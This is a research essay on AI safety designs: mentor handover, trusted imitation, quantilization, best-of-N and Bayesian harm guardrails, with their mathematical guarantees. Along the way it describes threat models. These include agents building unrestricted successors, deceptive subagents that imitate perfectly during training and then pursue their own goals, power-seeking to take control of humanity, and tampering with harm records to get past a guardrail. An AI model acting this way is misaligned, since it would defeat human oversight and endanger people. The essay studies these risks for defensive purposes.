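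- **The mentors.** The guarantee is useful only if the mentors never cause the bad event themselves, even when they inherit a situation that other policies created. Nobody has studied how realistic that is.
- **Successors.** The agent might build another agent without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over from the original might be powerless to stop the new one.
- **Tuning.** They report no experiments, so nobody knows whether any value of L is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

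Successors seem to be the most serious problem, because mentors may have launched software many times before. The guarantee would help only if some simple condition distinguished a dangerous launch from the mentors' earlier ones.

The agent also plans as if it would never have to yield to a mentor. Similarly, in some earlier proposals for shutdown buttons, the agent plans as if nobody would ever press the button. Ebtekar and Cohen worry that a shutdown-button agent might learn that its operators expect the button to work, and might then play dead or seek power to protect its reward. They expect their design to be more robust, because the trigger is inside the agent and a mentor can take over when something unexpected goes wrong.

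The bounds also get worse as L grows. Suppose L is 2⁵⁰, the discount factor is 0.99, there is one mentor and the true environment has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The paper's bound on the expected number of steps at which V is −1 or lower is about 8 × 10¹⁸. Its bound on the agent's total squared shortfall against the mentor is no better than the trivial one until after 10⁹⁷ steps. The true figures may be much smaller, but nobody has shown this.

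### What approximation does to the guarantees

Any working version would have to replace the universal mixture with an approximation, such as a neural network trained to predict how environments respond. Suwandi, writing in October 2026, examines what happens to the guarantees when the agent chooses its own actions. Let η be the network's average excess prediction error per training episode, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. The total squared error in a particular environment μ can then be of order

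K(μ) + κ · η · 2^K(μ)

The factor 2^K(μ) appears because an environment with a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)) contributes only that share of the training episodes, so a large error there hardly affects the average. The factor κ measures how poorly the training data cover the agent's actions. If the agent always does something that the policy that generated the training data did only 1% of the time, κ is at least 100. If η is 0.001 bits, K(μ) is 20 bits and κ is 100, the second term is about 100,000.

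Infinitely many computable environments reach this worst case, up to a constant factor. The two penalties do not always multiply. If the agent cannot tell the possible environments apart before any of the predictions that matter, only κ applies.

A planner makes the problem worse because it looks for high predicted rewards, including mistaken ones. Suwandi gives an example in which the training policy chooses randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps. One sequence of actions has a 25% chance of reward, but the network predicts 75%, while every other sequence has a 50% chance. Random choices produce that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to η, but the planner will choose that sequence every time.

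The trigger at −1 is especially sensitive to the network's errors. Let b be the largest error the network could make in the probability of any future event, under any plan the agent might consider. The approximate agent's V can be wrong by as much as (L + 1) · b. Designers can raise the threshold by this amount so that the approximate agent never misses a handover that the ideal agent would make. But V is never above 1, so once (L + 1) · b reaches 2, the agent always hands over. With L at 2⁵⁰, avoiding this would require b to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The training guarantee is also weakest in situations that were rare in training, which is where the trigger matters most. If a situation had a one-in-a-million chance in training, the limit on the network's error from then on is a million times η.

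Even an approximation that always hands control to the mentor at the right moments might not be safe. Suwandi considers two equally likely environments. In one, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both actions have an expected reward of 1/2, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0. A slight training error makes the approximate agent prefer action 1. With a threshold of zero, neither agent hands control to the mentor. But if failure means no reward, in the first environment the ideal agent never fails and its approximation always does, however small the error.

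The ideal agent is no safer on average here, since it would fail in the other environment. Suwandi also says this is not a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. But it does show that checking that a trained agent hands over when the ideal one would is not enough to conclude that it avoids the same events.

### Bringing the designs to language models

AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London whose core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, said in its launch announcement that its approach is heavily inspired by Cohen's work on conservative versions of AIXI. It aims to develop these agents further, build practical versions for agents based on language models, and persuade leading developers to adopt them. It considers success plausible only if alignment turns out to be easy and there is somewhat more time before superintelligence.

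The plan assumes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods become more like AIXI as they become more capable. AIXI Labs says that this claim "needs to be made more rigorous". One commenter on the announcement accepted that a theorist could define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but saw little reason to expect real systems to do so. AIXI treats reward as something to collect, whereas developers use it as a signal to produce the behaviour they want. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reward it over short episodes in which they can judge the results fairly easily and the model has little chance to tamper with the reward. The commenter thought a better model would be an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn.

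The objection is strongest against using AIXI to predict how language-model agents will behave. It is weaker against using AIXI to design a safeguard, since developers could add a handover rule to an agent that does not resemble AIXI. They would still need value estimates that fall sharply in new situations, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training on rewards to produce them. A member of the lab said the lab would probably argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

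Another commenter suggested a test system in which a language model proposes the possible actions and writes programs that calculate the reward. The system would not be superintelligent, but it should be enough to study the safety properties that interest the lab. The lab already called a similar idea MC-AIXI-LLM, after an earlier approximation of AIXI that plans by random sampling.

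## What follows when the policy is trusted only for particular harms

All the designs so far depend on a policy that people can trust, whether a machine imitates it, asks it for help or hands control to it. That trust can be limited to particular harms. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give randomly sampled people as an example of a trusted policy, and say that such a policy only has to avoid the specific bad outcomes that the designers want to avoid.

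To make this precise, we have to say which harm we mean, in which situations, and how unlikely it must be. We trust a policy τ for a bad event B if

τ(B | h) ≤ δ for every history h in H

Here τ(B | h) is the probability that B happens within a stated period if τ takes over after history h, δ is the risk we accept, and H is the set of histories that the trust covers. For example, we might trust the pharmacist not to fill a prescription above the limit without phoning, with a δ of one in a million per year, as long as the pharmacy is running normally. This trust doesn't cover overcharging customers, or anything the pharmacist might do during an armed robbery.

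How large H has to be depends on the design. A plain imitator that updates on its own actions behaves like a policy drawn at the moment it takes over, so we need to trust τ only from the history up to that moment. A mentor has to be trusted much more widely, including in situations the agent has created.

The guarantees apply to each event separately. If w is the weight of τ when the plain imitator takes over, then for any event B

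w · τ(B) ≤ P(B) ≤ w · τ(B) + (1 − w)

The upper limit is the event bound. The lower limit holds because the imitator follows τ with probability w, so a good imitator must reproduce the pharmacist's faults. Suppose w is 0.99 and the pharmacist has a 90% chance of overcharging somebody this month. The imitator's chance of doing so is then between 89.1% and 90.1%. More data would only bring that chance closer to 90%.

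We can also trust a policy for several harms at once. If each of twenty harms has a probability of at most one in a million under τ, the probability that any of them happens is at most one in 50,000. The imitator adds at most 1 − w to this total, rather than up to 1 − w for each harm, because all of its extra risk comes from a single draw.

### Imitating randomly sampled people

Suppose one person in 10,000 would do a certain harm if given the opportunity, and every use of the imitator provides that opportunity. A perfect imitator of randomly sampled people then has a one in 10,000 chance of doing the harm in any one use. Over a million uses, the probability that it does the harm at least once depends on how often it samples a new person.

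| | New person for each use | Same person for all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one harm | almost 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance that every use goes wrong | 10^(−4,000,000) | 0.01% |

Both versions imitate correctly. If the harm is theft, designers may prefer to draw a new person each time, because about a hundred thefts is a predictable loss that they can insure against. If a single instance would be a catastrophe, they should much prefer to draw one person and accept a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The preference changes again if the harm requires many participants, as a coup does. Independent draws would give about a hundred willing copies among a million, while a single draw has a small chance of making all million willing.

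Designers have some control over this. An imitator that begins every use from the same trusted history, with no memory of other uses, in effect draws a new person each time, while one that carries a single history through all its uses tends to stay with the same person. Designers could also draw three people independently for each use and act only when all three choose the same action. The chance that all three choose the harm is one in a trillion, or about one in a million over all the uses. Both figures assume the imitator is accurate, since an error in it could affect all three draws at once.

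### Why the harm is missing from the record

People may never have caused B because they were unwilling, because they were unable, or because the occasion never arose. Our pharmacist has never poisoned a patient on purpose, presumably by choice. The pharmacist has also never emptied the hospital's bank account, but may not know how. Nobody has offered the pharmacist a million-dollar bribe, so the pharmacist has never taken one.

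A record without B fits all of these explanations. To show unwillingness, we need refusals by people who had the means and the opportunity, and supporting a small δ takes many of them. If n randomly sampled people had the opportunity and all refused, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of people would have accepted. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 would accept therefore takes about 30,000 refusals.

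The reason for trusting the policy matters because an imitator may work faster than a person, run in many copies at once, face new situations or serve as the base for an optimizer.

| Reason for the absence | Greater speed | More copies | Histories no person has faced | Added optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | Mostly survives | Survives if the copied people are unwilling | Uncertain | Survives only under suitable limits |
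| Inability | Weakens | Weakens | May disappear with new tools | Usually disappears |
| Lack of occasion | Occasions come sooner | Occasions come more often | Disappears if they supply the occasion | Optimizer may create the occasion |

An imitator that works a thousand times as fast as a person could finish a forty-year project in about two weeks, and a million copies could attempt projects that no person could organize. Inability that comes from ignorance should last longer than inability that comes from a lack of time or labor, because an accurate imitator is as ignorant as the person at each step, though it might have time to learn. Speed and copying also make temptations more frequent. If a person meets a serious temptation once in a million working days, a thousand copies that each work ten times as fast will meet one about every hundred days.

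Unwillingness is the most durable of these protections, but some apparent unwillingness may be fear of getting caught. If human overseers cannot keep up with a million fast copies, and the history shows this, a perfect imitator will do whatever the person would do unwatched. Nobody has been in that position, so we can only guess what people would do.

Inability protects particularly poorly once optimization is added, because an optimizer searches for whatever works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions pursuing a fixed objective with enough skill leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour is safe. The danger under those conditions comes from competence, so a long record of harmless incompetence is little evidence that a competent machine would be safe. Unwillingness can survive optimization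 if τ would never do the harm and the designers limit the optimizer's KL divergence from τ itself. Limiting the divergence from a plain imitator of τ does not preserve that unwillingness.

### Trusting people not to cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter in effect apply narrow trust to one very large harm. They argue that an advanced imitator would probably not take total control of humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction. Their argument, which *AI Magazine* published in November 2025, has three premises:

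1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be a bad imitation in two ways and easy to distinguish from a person.

The first premise may reflect inability more than unwillingness. Many people have sought power, and perhaps the only reason none has gained total control is that none was able to. If speed or large numbers of copies gave an imitator that ability, the premise would no longer offer much protection. The second premise is about unwillingness, so it would still apply after an imitator had gained control. But it allows for a few exceptions and covers only extinction. Someone who would never accept extinction might still rule as a tyrant, and a good imitator would copy that too.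 The third premise has to hold in situations unlike any in the record, where an imitator's accuracy is hardest to establish.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, raise a related worry that training on human text may teach a language model human drives such as self-preservation, without its designers intending or noticing it. They consider such drives potentially dangerous in a system with superhuman capabilities. Cohen also co-wrote this paper. Its position is compatible with the 2025 argument because that argument is about extinction caused by an imitator, whereas the 2026 paper covers misalignment more broadly, including in models trained further by reinforcement learning.

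Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers objections, several of which involve a *subagent*, a part of the imitator that pursues a goal of its own. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested how a good predictor might come to contain one. As Cohen and Hutter restate his argument, prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to, and the goal of those decisions is accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the subagent that directs attention will try to gain that control.

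Cohen and Hutter reply that accuracy on the next prediction is a very short-term goal. They add that the subagent could believe either that its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction, or that they affect the Earth through a computer there. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because computers are built so that a computation has no visible outside effect until it finishes. The first belief is simpler, so a subagent that follows Occam's razor should prefer it.

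Cohen and Hutter argue that the second belief adds complexity even if a good predictor of people already has a model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on, because that model includes only the actions that the subagent really takes. To choose between actions, the subagent must also represent what would happen if it took others, and the added complexity comes from linking those possible actions to the state of a particular computer.

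This argument makes it reasonable to think that the subagent would mostly ignore the outside world, but not that it would rule out affecting it. Its short-term goal gives it less reason to do so, because even a takeover could improve only one prediction. The objection also applies mainly to practical approximations, and not directly to the ideal Bayes mixture, which includes every hypothesis and never has to allocate attention.

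Yudkowsky made the related argument in 2023 that an imitator that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere, and that the reasoning might conclude that the best means is control over people. Cohen and Hutter reply, much as they do to Krueger, that imitating human planning does not require optimal planning. They also distinguish producing a plan from carrying it out. Suppose part of the imitator works out how someone could manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. No emails go out just because the plan exists in memory. Computing a plan would also carry it out only if the available actions were writing values to those memory locations, and predicting what a person would do doesn't require simulating that kind of planning. This seems right for a machine that only imitates, but an optimizer built on top of the imitator might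 use the same planning ability.

The last objection comes from a 2019 paper on *deceptive alignment* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, the worry is that training a neural network might produce a subagent that knows it is in training. The subagent would imitate people perfectly so that training doesn't change its parameters, then pursue its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, although Hubinger thinks the argument applies to machine learning in general.

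They have two further replies. First, the subagent does not need to believe that the world continues after the next parameter update, since nothing after that point affects the accuracy that training selects for. Second, the subagent could not protect its parameters. During training, all it can usefully do is approve the output of another part of the network, which computes what a person would do. A component that always answered "yes" would do this just as well, so training should gradually put the subagent's parameters to better use.

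The second reply depends on how the network is built, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it is inconclusive. It also does not carry over to a Bayes mixture, which has no parameters for training to reuse, so it does not settle the dispute about treacherous hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that the existential risk from imitators is small, and far smaller than the risk from agents that plan over the long term. They want regulators to restrict long-term planners without placing the same burdens on imitators. That distinction is useful even to someone who thinks "probably safe" is not good enough when the risk is extinction.

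### Doing better than the people in the record

An imitator cannot do much better than the people it imitates, except by working faster and in greater numbers. If other methods produce more capable machines, developers will have a strong incentive to use those instead. One response, called *iterated amplification*, is to record a person working with a team of imitators, train a new imitator on that record, and repeat. But errors can build up. If each imitator has a 1% chance of drawing the wrong policy, the chance that at least one does so in ten rounds is almost 10%. The later rounds also rely on people directing teams of machines, and we have no long record of how safely people do that.

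Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more direct compromise called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designers choose a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. They then rank these actions by expected utility, and the machine chooses at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the best 10%.

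Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

If c is 1 when a bad event B happens and 0 otherwise, then P(B) ≤ γ(B)/q. Like the event bound, this covers harms that nobody has listed. Quantilization achieves the highest expected utility of any method whose guarantee holds for every possible cost. Any such method must keep each action's probability at or below 1/q times its original value, and expected utility is highest when the method raises the highest-ranked actions to that limit first.

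Quantilization controls rare harms much better than a limit on KL divergence alone, even when the KL divergence from γ is the same. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under γ, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 can raise that chance to at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An optimizer limited only by that KL divergence could raise the chance of the same event to about 38%.

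It can also use a plain imitator as its base. The bound then becomes

P(B) ≤ ( w · τ(B) + 1 − w ) / q

In the earlier example, hypotheses in which the pharmacist stops phoning in 2040 had about a millionth of the weight. If the true policy has essentially all the rest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of following them.

The guarantee depends on how likely the harm is under the base distribution γ. If one sampled person in 10,000 would do the harm and q is 0.01, the risk in each use can be as high as 1%, and a million separate uses could produce 10,000 harms. A common objection to machines that aim for "good enough" results is that they might build a maximizer to do their work. Quantilization can discourage this, but, as MIRI notes, only if such delegation is unlikely under γ.

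Repeated choices are a serious weakness. Suppose the machine chooses from the top half of its options at every step. No single action becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular sequence of twenty actions could become about a million times as likely. To avoid this, designers could rank whole plans and choose once, but a plan for a year is much harder to sample and evaluate than one for the next minute.

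The bound is also of little use if ordinary actions have high expected costs offset by equally high benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses this case by dividing true performance into explicit reward, which the machine receives, and implicit reward, which it does not. Suppose the demonstrators' average implicit reward is at least −k. If implicit reward can never be positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. If implicit reward can be positive or negative without limit, there is no such guarantee, because the demonstrators might do as much unrecorded good as harm while the quantilizer selects only their harmful actions.

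Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the reward was for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the optimizers on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

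Language-model developers use a related method called *best-of-N*, which generates N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that this makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single draw from the model. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer, best-of-16 raises that chance to at most 16 in a million. But a larger N also makes it more likely that the returned answer scores highly only because of an error in the reward.

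To avoid this, they derive a method that samples from the top 1/M of the model's answers, which is quantilization with q = 1/M. In practice, the model generates N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M, rounded up. Let ε be the average disagreement between the learned reward and true preferences over which of two typical answers is better. The part of the performance bound due to reward errors then grows like M · ε, whereas for best-of-N it grows roughly like N · ε. If ε = 0.001, N = 1000 and M = 20, this part is 0.02 for their method and 1 for best-of-N, ignoring constants and logarithms. These results concern how often people would prefer the chosen answer, but the method also makes no answer more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, and that limit applies to rare harms too.

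### Estimating the probability of a harm at run time

If designers can say what counts as harm, another option is to estimate the probability of harm before each action and block the action if the estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies such *guardrails*. Their hypotheses are about the world rather than the pharmacist, so the method does not need a person who reliably avoids the harm. It could cover harms we do not trust the pharmacist to avoid, such as overcharging, and could allow an agent to do better than any person.

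They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can be dangerous if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead uses the highest risk any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true risk. The guardrail consults only the top set, which it forms as the pessimistic imitator does. A small enough α makes the true theory very likely to stay in that set. As long as it does, the highest risk predicted there for any action is at least that action's true risk.

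Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 equally likely theories about how well each arm paid. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and when α is that small, the top set starts with all 1,024 theories.

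The risk permitted for each action also adds up. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, agents had a high death rate when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If an agent took 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, its chance of dying would be about 93%.

A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If an agent tampers with the records, later data will favour the theory about recorded harm. With a small enough α, both theories are probably in the top set until the recording first fails, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

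Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to keep the guardrail from being much too cautious, how to compute its estimates efficiently, and how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something the guardrail can predict. A capable agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

The guardrail could be a problem if it favored particular outcomes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore propose a predictor whose training never uses the consequences of the predictions it makes once deployed. It would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and training would not reward it for making any particular outcome happen. Separate code that people can inspect would do any planning, and the predictor would determine which of the resulting actions could go ahead.
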